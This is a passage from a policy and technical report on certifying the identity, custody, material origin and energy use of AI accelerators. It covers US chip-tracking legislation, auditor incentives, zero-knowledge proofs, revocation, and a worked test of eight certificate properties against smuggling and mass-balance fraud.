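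The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, recalled that NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

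Foster's account is second-hand and comes from someone who wants the bill to pass, but it fits the technical evidence. NVIDIA's recent accelerators already have device keys and can answer a remote challenge, and IAPS thinks a firmware update could probably add the rest. In December 2025 NVIDIA also announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. The association's description "untested" is better supported, because nobody has published a trial of timed replies on a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat.

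Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. No location check can tell these two cases apart, which is a reason to check customers as well. But the owner of a chip that is in Shenzhen when it should be in Singapore still needs to know where it is.

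rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has already made one type of authorisation for overseas buyers depend on their ability to show that chips have stayed in the intended country. The bureau names timed replies as a possible method.

As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the annual defence bill but not yet law, and its wording may differ from the March version. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed it and related measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds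 AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, confirms the inclusion and says that both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would give accelerators an equivalent of the check that phone networks make, but it would also be much closer to an off-switch.

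### Location as a test of the last custody record

A timed reply tests only the most recent entry in a compute certificate. If that entry places an accelerator in a Tokyo data centre and the chip answers a Tokyo landmark within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark, because the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum. This check would expose the reseller described earlier, who recorded 500 accelerators as installed and then shipped them elsewhere, since the chips could no longer answer in time. It doesn't identify a chip's owner or earlier holders, because a chip that changes hands within the same building replies just as quickly.

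Location evidence also gives a little support to an energy claim. If a company says it runs its accelerators on Norwegian hydropower, their response times should be consistent with a location in Norway. But a circle 300 kilometres across can cover several grid regions, and one 1,000 kilometres across can cover several countries, so the verifier would still need the meter readings and the site address.

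A location check does not help trace an accelerator's materials, because the tin in its solder came from the same mine wherever the chip is now.

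## Who signs the certificate and how much they must disclose

Physical checks can show which chip a certificate describes and roughly where that chip is, but a buyer has to rely on the signer for the entries on tin, wafers and electricity. No company observes the whole route from ore to data centre, so any issuer knows some entries first-hand and repeats what others report for the rest. The main candidates for issuer also have different reasons to distort what they report.

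| Issuer | What it can observe | What it could gain from a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Device keys, designs, orders, suppliers' reports | Sales to customers who require a clean record |
| Foundry, packager or smelter | Its own production, purchases and meters | A higher price, or cover for a leak or a banned input |
| Auditor paid by the company it audits | Whatever the company shows during the visit | Next year's contract |
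| Industry body | Records from many members, side by side | Membership fees and a better name for the industry |
| Government | Customs data, and whatever it can compel at home | Exports, or an advantage in a trade dispute |

The designer is the obvious party to sign the certificate because its name is on the product and it certifies the device key. But most designers of AI chips are "fabless", meaning they pay foundries to make their chips, so what they enter about a wafer is second-hand. The foundry knows the facts, but it may be the only party that does. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that NIST's draft framework overlooked fabless companies and the distributors that sell many chips.

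Multiple signatures help only if the signers observed the facts separately. If each checker misses a false entry 20 percent of the time, two checkers working independently will both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If the second only reads the first one's report, both will still miss it 20 percent of the time. Each party should therefore sign the entries it observed, and the designer, who ties the entries to the device key, should mark everything else as a supplier's statement.

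### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it can't show which mattered most.

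A smelter that picks and pays its auditor creates the same conflict. Approving audit firms in advance, as the Responsible Minerals Initiative does, should keep out incompetent ones, but an approved firm still wants to be hired again. The Gujarat remedy would work fairly well for metals, where a second laboratory can repeat an assay, but less well for a purchase ledger, because a second auditor would be reading the same invoices.

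### The chip industry's case for secrecy

Buyers could check an issuer's work more easily if they could see the records behind it. In its October 2025 comments to NIST, the Semiconductor Industry Association said its members object to sharing such records because they regard the names of their material suppliers and other vendors as trade secrets, and a chip company's customer may also be its competitor. If such a customer learned which outside firm had helped design a chip, it could hire away the engineers and build a replacement. The association also doubted that customers would store the data safely.

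A rival could look up every serial number in a company's product line, count the parts and map the company's sales, suppliers and customers, even if each answer were harmless on its own. The association therefore wants limits on who may query a traceability system, how often and about what. It called storing sensitive data in the system a "non-starter" and wants the system to hold only links, so that the data stays with its owner, who sets the terms of access.

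NIST had already accepted much of this. The 2025 draft by Pease and colleagues recommends access on a "need-to-know basis", limits on the rate of queries and defences against bulk extraction. It would let external auditors ask broader questions than competitors could. When NIST released the final framework, it said that suppliers could verify their products "without sharing trade secrets". That is slightly overstated, because if a buyer can't open a record, its hash shows only that the record hasn't changed.

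The two sides disagree more about how to record what happens inside a factory. The draft suggested future record types for processing or converting a material, splitting an item and modifying it. The association asked NIST to delete them and leave these steps to each manufacturer, even though these are the steps where a material's origin gets lost. It does want companies to link incoming materials to outgoing ones, but only the company itself would know whether the link was right.

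Worries about competitors are reasonable and justify keeping supplier names from most buyers, but not from a customs officer who has to decide whether a shipment contains metal from Xinjiang. A link is of no use to that officer if its owner can refuse to open it or has gone out of business. A certificate built on links therefore needs to state who may open each one, how quickly the owner must respond and who keeps a copy.

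### Two US rules that settled for a declaration

The US Commerce Department faced this choice when it wrote a rule restricting certain technology with ties to China or Russia in internet-connected vehicles. It first proposed that companies provide a hardware bill of materials. The final rule, published in January 2025, instead requires a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which had opposed the bill of materials, attributes the change to feedback from industry.

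The other test is Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. From 23 December 2027, it bars US agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from others that the government adds to the list. The FAR Council's *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposal from the body that writes federal purchasing rules, would require sellers to make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that their products comply, but would not require anyone to hire an independent auditor. A seller that lacks the information would have to get its direct suppliers to inquire and certify in turn, and could rely on their answers in good faith unless it had reason to doubt them.

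Suppose a server maker sells a US agency an AI server with flash storage. It asks the drive maker whether YMTC made the flash chips, and the drive maker asks its own supplier. If each company certifies that the answer is no, the agency receives one sentence from the server maker. If the answer is yes, the server maker must disclose what it knows about who made the chips and which plants designed, fabricated, packaged and tested them, so the government would receive the most detail about products that fail the check.

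The FAR Council considered requiring evidence such as a bill of materials, but decided against it for now because of the likely cost and the industry's current level of use. It expects the consequences of a false certification to deter cheating. The inquiries will probably be shallow, since the Council allows about four hours and $380 for each of 229,500 suppliers to check one product. It also expects about 115 manufacturers to spend $152 million in the first year removing banned chips from their products, or roughly $1.3 million each. That is over a thousand times the cost of checking a product, so a manufacturer has little reason to look harder than it must.

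PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the proposal overly broad and burdensome. The Box Commons, a little-known group, objected in its *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026) that nobody would independently verify where AI accelerators come from. The second objection matters more for a compute certificate, because a declaration that nobody checks adds little to a supplier's word.

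*FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the proposal the last step before a final rule. Comments closed in April 2026, and no final rule appears to have come out by early December.

Either rule could make its declarations more useful with little extra work. A company could compile its bill of materials when it signs, keep the document private and include a cryptographic commitment to it in the declaration. If a dispute arose three years later, a regulator could demand the document and use the commitment to check that nobody had rewritten it.

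### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A supplier can also reveal one entry in a record and keep the others secret. Suppose an auditor certifies a solder maker's tin purchase in a record with five fields: smelter, country, weight, audit date and price. The auditor hashes each field together with its own random number and signs the list of five hashes. The solder maker can then give a customs officer the country and its random number while keeping the smelter and price hidden. The officer hashes the two together and finds the result on the signed list, which shows that the auditor vouched for the country.

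The internet standard for this method is RFC 9901, according to *ADR-0077* (2026), a software project's design note. An auditor could instead sign each field separately, but would then have to include the record's number in every field to stop the solder maker from combining the country from one delivery with the audit date from another. With either method, the supplier chooses which fields to show and can leave out an unfavorable audit date, so the certificate has to specify which fields a verifier is entitled to see.

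Sometimes the buyer only needs to know that the smelter is on an approved list. The auditor could look up the name and sign a statement that it is listed. A Merkle proof, like the one Cankaya proposed for chip identifiers, would let the buyer confirm this without relying on the auditor's look-up, but it would disclose the smelter's name.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the name too. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27565 (ISO, 2026) covers the three properties that define such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier, soundness means that a false claim almost always fails, and zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

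In a simple design, the prover disguises the calculation with fresh random numbers and commits to every part of it. The verifier picks a part at random, and the prover opens it. Each opened part looks random on its own, so it reveals nothing, but a lying prover can't prepare a valid answer for every part the verifier might pick. If a false claim has a one-half chance of passing one round, its chance of passing 40 rounds is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Other designs replace the verifier's choices with the output of a hash function, so the prover can send the whole proof in one message.

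### A smelter on an approved list

Suppose an industry body approves 256 smelters and publishes the root *R* of a Merkle tree of their names. A solder maker buys tin from one of them, whose name is *s*. An auditor who has seen the invoices signs a record that contains a commitment *C* in place of the name. The solder maker knows *s*, the random number *r* in the commitment, and the path *p*, which consists of the eight hashes that connect *s* to the root. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of *s*, *r* and *p* for which

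*C* = hash(*s*, *r*) and root(*s*, *p*) = *R*

The buyer needs only *C*, *R* and the proof. A valid proof shows that the name inside the commitment is one of the 256 without revealing which. The random number keeps the buyer from guessing the name.

The proof doesn't show that the tin came from that smelter. A dishonest solder maker could commit to any approved name, so an auditor who has seen the invoices has to sign *C*. The auditor could also have checked the name against the approved list, so at first the proof only saves the buyer from having to trust the auditor with that check, which is the easiest step. The proof becomes more useful when the list changes, because the solder maker can show that the same smelter is on the new list without another visit from the auditor.

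Hardware companies already use some of these tools, mostly to establish identity. Platform certificates are signed lists of parts, and buyers of metal check named smelters against audit lists. The Trusted Computing Group long ago added a form of zero-knowledge proof to its TPM specification so that a security chip can prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. That protects the owner's privacy, but a compute certificate has to identify the exact chip. The use of zero-knowledge proofs for supply-chain records seems to be at the proposal stage. The 2025 draft by Pease and colleagues mentions them only as something that could help, and leaves further work on privacy for later.

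### What a yes or no leaves out

A buyer who sees only a "yes" has to rely on the industry body's list of approved smelters, including any mistakes in it. If the body wrongly approved 5 of the 256 smelters, the proofs for those 5 would be as valid as any other. A buyer who knew the smelter's name could search for news reports, compare the smelter's claims with trade data or send its own inspector, but the proof alone doesn't include the name.

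Secrecy also makes double counting harder to find, because if a smelter has sold more certified tin than it had, its customers can't discover that they share a supplier.

Hiding the data behind each answer doesn't fully protect the supplier either. Each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the smelter is in Asia or whether it also refines tantalum, can halve the number of candidates. Eight well-chosen questions are enough to single out one smelter in 256. A system that uses zero-knowledge proofs therefore still needs the limits on queries that the chip industry wants.

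The best compromise is probably to give different verifiers different amounts of detail. Most buyers would receive only the proof, while an auditor or regulator could demand *s* and *r*, hash them and check that the result is *C*, so the solder maker couldn't give the regulator a different name from the one used in the buyer's proof.

### Withdrawing a certificate

A certificate may have to be withdrawn because an entry was false, a signing key was stolen, or the issuer proved dishonest. The issuer can't edit the old record without breaking the chain of hashes, so it should sign a correction that refers to the original, and verifiers should check for corrections before relying on a certificate.

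If a verifier has to ask the issuer whether each chip's certificate has been withdrawn, the issuer learns which chips the verifier holds. The issuer can avoid this by publishing a list with one bit per certificate, set to 1 if it has withdrawn that certificate. A list for 10 million accelerators takes up 1.25 megabytes, so a cloud company can download the whole list every day and look up its own chips in private.

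Material claims also need dates. If a smelter passes its audit in March and fails in September, the tin it sold in April may still be acceptable, unless the September audit finds that the smelter had been faking its books since January. In that case, the issuer has to find every accelerator that contains the April tin. When the records hold only commitments, the solder maker may be the only company able to identify those accelerators, so it should be required to report by a deadline. The FAR Council's proposed purchasing rule would give contractors 72 hours to report a banned chip, although the law allows up to 60 days.

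Removing an issuer is even harder. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created false certificates for Google and other websites. When browser makers stopped trusting the company, genuine certificates that the Dutch government was using stopped working too. Distrusting NVIDIA's root certificate would cast doubt on most of the world's AI accelerators at once, so buyers would be under heavy pressure to keep trusting it. If data-centre operators also issued certificates, buyers could fall back on those.

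### Liability and cost

Penalties can discourage honest reports as well as false ones, because a company that expects punishment for finding a problem may prefer not to look. Section 5949 therefore contains safe harbours. According to the FAR Council, a contractor that reports a banned chip in another company's product would face no civil liability because of the report, and the government couldn't use the report as grounds to judge the contractor unfit for contracts. A contractor that reports a banned chip in its own product gets this protection only if it has made a documented effort to identify and remove such chips.

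A compute certificate could apply the same principle by holding each signer liable for what it could observe. A smelter would be liable for a false ledger, and a chip designer for ignoring signs that the ledger was false. A designer liable for every supplier's error would probably refuse to sign, but if good faith excused everyone, a false statement made early in the supply chain could reach the buyer without anyone being liable.

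The FAR Council estimates that its proposal would cost $1.86 billion over ten years, with about 97 percent falling on the public, mainly contractors and their suppliers. In the first year, companies would spend more on reading the rule ($194 million) than on the inquiries ($139 million). These figures are a poor guide to the cost of a compute certificate, which would cover far fewer products but require much more information about each one.

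Lightman and colleagues expect the cost of tracing chips to fall mostly on the final consumer. Some buyers may accept that. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA says that defence, car and cloud companies are prepared to pay. Cloud companies want help tracing chips that silently corrupt data. Siemens sells tools for this work, so his view may be optimistic. But Nitza Basoco of Teradyne says that her former employer resisted giving its chips readable identifiers until it learned that the final customer required them.

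Packaging companies have been slower to invest. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells them data systems, says some are now losing business because they can't record which die went into which package. Their margins are thin, and most of the benefit goes to the cloud company. A fee on each accelerator, paid by its buyer, would shift some of the cost to those who benefit. It could also fund a common pool to pay auditors, as in Gujarat, so that smelters would no longer choose and pay their own.

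## The smallest set of properties, tested one by one

No standards body has published a list of what a compute certificate must contain. The eight properties below are inferred from the schemes, experiments and frauds described so far, and someone else could reasonably group them differently.

A property is necessary for a claim if, without it, a false certificate could pass every remaining check. To test this, we remove one property from a certificate that has all eight and look for a lie that now passes. We remove the properties one at a time because, if two checks catch the same lie, each looks unnecessary while the other is in place. The test assumes that somebody wants to cheat. If the only danger were honest mistakes, a readable serial number would usually be enough.

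### What gets through when a property is missing

A certificate needs a **unique identity** so that it describes one chip and not a model or a batch. If it listed only the accelerator's model and the Arizona fab it came from, the reseller described earlier, with one documented accelerator and ten smuggled ones, could present it for all eleven. Comparing the identifier in the chip with the one in the certificate prevents this.

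If the reseller copies the identifier too, that comparison no longer helps. The certificate then needs **binding to the physical object**. Attestation provides this because the ten smuggled chips can't sign a fresh challenge with the key named in the certificate. Raw materials have nothing equivalent. In *Aligning upstream and downstream agendas*, Merket, Elnour and colleagues (2026) warn that people can duplicate or swap the codes on bags of ore.

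A smuggler could also found a company, generate a signing key and sign a certificate for a smuggled server, and every hash and signature would verify. An **accountable issuer** is a legal entity that the verifier can identify, that was in a position to observe the fact, and that is liable if the entry is false. Identifying the entity can be hard. Sayari points out that there is no universal register of companies, so finding out whether a distant supplier has a sanctioned owner means piecing together records from several countries. Lightman and colleagues report that the government group's goals at NIST's January 2026 workshop included rules requiring chip suppliers to identify themselves by standard organisation numbers.

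**Linked and dated custody records** expose a reseller who claims to have bought a chip straight from a distributor when a banned company held it for six months in between. The chip would still pass its key check and the distributor is real, so no other check would reveal the extra holder. But the shipping record has to name the recipient. In the 2025 draft by Pease and colleagues, the example shipment data are the carrier, tracking number, mode of transport and expected arrival. With only those fields, the banned company could take delivery, sign nothing, and pass the shipment's details to the reseller, who would then sign for it, leaving an unexplained six-month gap between the shipment and the signature as the only trace.

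A certificate for metals needs a **stated custody model with conserved quantities**. Otherwise, a smelter could buy a little certified ore, mix it with cheaper ore and sell all its output as certified by reusing the genuine papers from the small purchase. An early version of the UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP) calls this "mass balance fraud" and proposes that a certifier or industry association act as a quota manager, certifying output only on evidence of matching input. Nobody can check output against the mass-balance limit unless the certificate gives the custody model and the weight. The current UNTP text also requires every custody model to keep ineligible material out, however the model counts volumes.

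An energy claim needs a **metered amount, a time, a place and cancelled energy certificates**. Suppose an operator claims that a server ran entirely on solar power in December. Without a meter reading, the operator can understate the server's electricity use. Without times, it can count solar power from summer afternoons against electricity used on winter nights, and without a place, it can count a solar farm on another continent's grid. If nobody has cancelled the certificates, the operator can also sell them to someone else. Matching metered use each hour to cancelled certificates from the same grid catches all four problems, provided the meter readings are accurate.

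Checking certificates for **uniqueness and completeness against a registry** exposes an owner who sells 100 of 500 accelerators and presents valid certificates for the other 400. Materials have the same weakness. Transport & Environment's *Used Cooking Oil*, a campaign group's report on biofuel, describes how a producer that receives 50 tonnes of used oil a month can have the same oil certified in two separate audits and receive certificates for 100 tonnes. Each set of accounts balances on its own, so someone has to compare the two schemes to find the duplicate. The European Commission's biofuel database makes this easier by registering each company once and linking it to every scheme it belongs to.

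Finally, a certificate needs **current validity**, because its signature still verifies after someone has stolen the signing key or the smelter has failed an audit. The verifier must check the dates and look for withdrawals and corrections.

### How the minimum depends on the claim

The table shows the results of the test for each of the four claims. "Fleet only" means the property is necessary for a claim about all of an owner's chips but not for a claim about one chip.

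| Property | Identity | Custody | Material origin | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding to the physical object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountable issuer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linked and dated custody records | No | Yes | Yes, from source to finished package | Yes, for plants, sites and dates |
| Custody model and conserved quantities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
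| Metered energy with time, place and cancellation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Uniqueness and completeness | Fleet only | Fleet only | Yes | Yes |
| Current validity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a single accelerator, an identity claim therefore needs four properties, a custody claim five, a material-origin claim seven and an energy claim all eight. Identifying one chip doesn't require the registry, because a chip whose key nobody has stolen can't answer challenges from two places at once. Claims about the chip's tin or electricity do require it, because both come from a shared pool and another customer may have claimed the same share. Electricity needs a custody model for a similar reason. The certificate has to state that the claim is book and claim, and the shares assigned to all the machines on a meter must not add up to more than the meter's reading.

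A weaker claim requires fewer properties. A company that claims only that the tin it bought in 2025 came from audited smelters does not need chip identifiers or device keys, but its customers learn nothing about any particular accelerator.

Cryptography alone can check only a few of the properties. It can show that a chip holds the right key, that a record hasn't changed and that a particular company signed it. Custody, quantities, energy, completeness and revocation depend on records from someone other than the party making the claim, such as the other side of a handover, the smelter's other customers or the electricity registry. Inspection is necessary where there is neither a key nor a second record, as with a capacitor in a sealed package, a bag of ore, a meter that may be wired to a different rack, or a room full of accelerators that nobody registered.

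Testing the object doesn't replace the records either. UNTP gives the example of a laboratory report that reads "100% cotton", which doesn't show whether the cotton is organic. Similarly, a test that detects tin in an accelerator doesn't show how the tin was sourced.

### A certificate for an eight-accelerator server

The certificate below and its figures are invented, although some figures follow estimates from earlier sections. The 160 grams of tin are eight times the roughly 20 grams that Falk and colleagues measured in an A100, and the manufacturing energy is eight times the rough estimate of 320 kilowatt-hours per card.

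| Field | Illustrative entry | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Serial number and the public key of its security chip | Server maker |
| Accelerators | Eight identifiers and eight public keys, in slots 1 to 8 | Chip designer for the keys, server maker for the slots |
| Manufacture | Wafer lots, plants and dates for every compute die and memory stack | Foundry, memory maker and packager |
| Custody | Linked records from the fab to a data centre in Oregon, installed on 4 May 2026 | Each holder |
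| Tin | 160 grams from Smelter T, under mass balance for the site over 2025 | Solder maker, smelter and auditor |
| Other materials | Unknown | Chip designer |
| Energy to make the accelerators | 2,560 kilowatt-hours, source unknown | Foundry, memory maker and packager |
| Energy to run the server | 4,320 kilowatt-hours in June 2026 on meter 7, of which 2,592 matched by the hour with wind power from the same grid | Operator |
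| Status | Where to find the registries and the list of withdrawn certificates | Chip designer |

The server drew an average of 6 kilowatts for 720 hours, for a total of 4,320 kilowatt-hours, and the wind power covers 60 percent of that. Two entries are deliberately marked "unknown" because it is better to admit a gap than to guess.

The order of the checks can follow that of a workload certificate. *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, a 2026 proposal for certifying what a model answered, has five steps. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), an auditor first traces the security chip's certificate to its maker's published root, then checks the chip's signature and the state of the system software, and only then compares the model and the answer with their recorded hashes. Working outwards from the key makes sense for hardware too, because there is no point in investigating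 the tin in a machine that isn't the one named. For the server, the verifier would:

1. check every signature, and that each signer is acceptable for that particular entry;
2. look for withdrawals, corrections and expired audits;
3. send a fresh challenge to the security chip and to each of the eight accelerators, and compare the replies with the nine public keys;
4. follow the custody records back to the fabs, checking the hashes, the dates, and that the sender and recipient agree at each handover;
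5. look up the eight identifiers in the chip registry, where each should appear once, under this owner;
6. get Smelter T's total input and certified sales, and apply the mass-balance limit;
7. compare the operator's figure with the meter record, add up the shares of every machine on the meter, and look up the cancelled energy certificates hour by hour.

Software could finish the first three steps within minutes. The later ones depend on how quickly other organisations answer.

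Suppose the server passes the first five steps. In 2025, Smelter T received ore containing 200 tonnes of certified tin and recovered 96 percent of it. Its stock of certified tin rose from 8 to 12 tonnes over the year, so it could sell at most 0.96 × 200 + 8 − 12 = 188 tonnes as certified. Its customers' claims add up to 180 tonnes, and the energy figures also agree, so the certificate passes. A buyer can say that these eight accelerators came from the named fabs through the named holders, and that Smelter T took in enough certified tin to cover them, but under mass balance the buyer can't say that any of that tin is in the solder.

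#### A swapped module

After delivery, a technician sells the accelerator in slot 5 and replaces it with a smuggled one of the same model, with a copied label. The first two steps still pass because the paperwork hasn't changed. The third step fails because the replacement's signature, though valid, comes from its own key instead of the one listed for slot 5. If the verifier had challenged only the server's security chip, it would have missed the swap. If it had tested two of the eight accelerators at random, it would have had a 25 percent chance of finding the replacement. It should test all eight, since challenges take almost no effort.

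*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar approach for whole clusters, in which a master processor would track the cluster's chips and include their identities in the certificate. This would reveal unauthorised additions and omissions. The paper also considers the possibility of a malicious processor. A verifier who challenges each accelerator directly has less need to trust the master processor.

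The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, since data centres replace faulty accelerators. An honest operator would have a signed record of the repair, and the registry would list the original module as returned or scrapped. If the original is unaccounted for, the verifier should ask about both it and its replacement.

#### A smelter that certified too much

Now suppose the server is intact, but Smelter T's customers claim a total of 215 tonnes. The first five steps pass, and the server's own 160 grams show no problem. The sixth step fails because the total is 27 tonnes over the limit of 188.

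No one can tell whether the server's tin belongs to the 27 tonnes, because all of the smelter's customers hold the same kind of certificate. The verifier should treat the tin entry as unproven for every customer until the smelter withdraws enough of those certificates. The entries for identity, custody and energy are unaffected, so the buyer doesn't have to reject the whole compute certificate.

The smelter might reply that it had started the year with 35 tonnes of certified tin, not 8. That would raise the limit to 192 + 35 − 12 = 215 tonnes, the amount it sold. To prevent a smelter from inflating its opening stock afterwards, that figure has to equal the closing stock it reported the year before. In the EU's biofuel database, traders could choose whether to register the stock they held at the start of 2024, according to the European Commission. A registry for certified metal should make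 registering opening stock compulsory.

### What existing schemes already cover

Most of the eight properties already exist in schemes built for other purposes. For metals, the newest of these schemes is the set of mass balance requirements published in 2026 as part of the ISO chain-of-custody standard.

| Scheme | What it contributes | What is missing for a compute certificate |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI device identifier | Unique identity | A key, materials, energy |
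| NVIDIA attestation | Unique identity, binding, revocation | Fab, owners, materials |
| AMD device provenance | Signed record of the wafer lot and fab | A key that ties the record to the chip |
| Platform certificate | Signed parts list tied to one machine | Keys for most of the parts |
| NIST traceability framework | Linked and dated custody records | Binding, which it assumes, and standard fields for origin and energy |
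| Tech Against Trafficking standard | Company, facility and origin records | Accounting for quantities, as far as Sayari's summary goes |
| Smelter audits | Independent check of a smelter's procedures | A link from the metal to a product |
| ISO mass balance | Custody model and conserved quantities | A link from the metal to a chip |
| Energy attribute certificates | Source of power, cancellation, uniqueness within a registry | A link from the power to a machine |

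The NIST format could hold much of the missing information. In the draft by Pease and colleagues, the example data for a manufactured part include a material lot, a machine number, and the process temperature and pressure. Chip companies could add the electricity used and the custody model in the same way. They should put these in the record itself, because the draft warns that outside documents, such as audit reports, may be inaccessible to some of the people who need them.

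Adding new fields would not close two of the gaps. No public registry lists all AI accelerators and their owners, so nobody outside the industry can check that a fleet is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry that owners must update at every sale as highly feasible and less than a year away. That estimate is plausible for building the database, but getting owners in many countries to use it could take much longer. The other gap is that no scheme in the table totals a smelter's certified sales across all its customers and links them to particular accelerators, so the second failure above would probably go unnoticed today.

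### Is the list too long?

Chip companies will object that nobody will adopt eight properties when the industry can't agree on who should pay for one, and good evidence supports them. Merket and colleagues conclude that uniform tracking from mine to product is rarely realistic across all supply chains. They also find that companies at the end of the chain often get most of the benefits while those near the mine bear a disproportionate share of the burden, and that rigid requirements could shut out small-scale miners.

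These are strong arguments against demanding all eight properties for every accelerator and every metal, but much weaker ones against requiring more properties only as a certificate claims more. A designer that already certifies device keys and publishes revocations is close to supporting an identity claim, and can mark the materials as unknown until its suppliers can document them. Merket and colleagues similarly recommend gradual improvement for minerals instead of a pass or fail, with tracking that starts where traders combine ore from many small mines. For hardware, tin from a few large smelters would be a sensible place to start.

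Companies may still leave everything unknown as long as customers accept it. Some participants at NIST's workshop seem to have expected this, since the notes on the government group's goals say governments must prove they are willing to enforce or reward adoption. A trial may also help settle how heavy the burden is. According to MHL News' *New Supply Chain Protocol Enables N-Tier Traceability*, the Responsible Business Alliance's pilot in mineral supply chains is testing whether companies can share data and reconcile different audit standards.

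### Is the list too short?

The opposite objection is harder to answer. A certificate can have all eight properties and still be false if the first record is a lie and the quantities are plausible.

A registry can keep accurate accounts of certificates from a project that nobody built, and other markets have had this problem. In September 2023, Germany's environment agency began investigating climate projects in China that had generated certificates for fuel suppliers, because it suspected that many of the projects didn't exist or couldn't have earned their certificates. By the following September, it had identified 45 projects with certificates for about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Argus Media's *German China UER probe involves 6mn t CO2e* (2024). The agency thought it could recover about two-thirds of that amount if necessary.

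The same kind of fraud is possible on a smaller scale with used cooking oil. A collector can overstate how much oil a restaurant supplied, then pass off unsustainable oil as the difference. Transport & Environment notes that certifiers in this market audit paperwork rather than physically test the oil, and that a site visit covers only one moment, which a cheat can prepare for. The group campaigns against these fuels and describes how fraud can happen, so its account is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often anyone exploits it.

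A trader with ore from a banned mine can pass the other checks, so the necessity test implies a ninth property for material origin, an independent check at the source. However, a certificate that required this check could not be issued for many materials. Germany's geological institute has a laboratory method, the Analytical Fingerprint, for checking the claimed origins of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from the African Great Lakes region, but Merket and colleagues stress that the cost and maturity of such methods vary greatly between minerals.

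The certificate can instead list the kind of evidence that supports each first record. Merket and colleagues use three levels: proof of intention, such as a supplier's code of conduct; proof of transaction, such as tags and custody records; and proof of origin, such as an isotope test. A buyer who sees "proof of transaction" listed for the tin knows that nobody has tested the ore.

Random checks at the source can also make repeated lying risky, even if each check is expensive. Suppose a trader files one false record a month, and inspectors test a random 5 percent of records with a method that always recognises a false one. The trader's chance of going undetected for a year is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. If the inspectors test 10 percent, the chance falls to 28 percent. A trader who files only one false record still has a 90 percent chance of going undetected at that higher rate.
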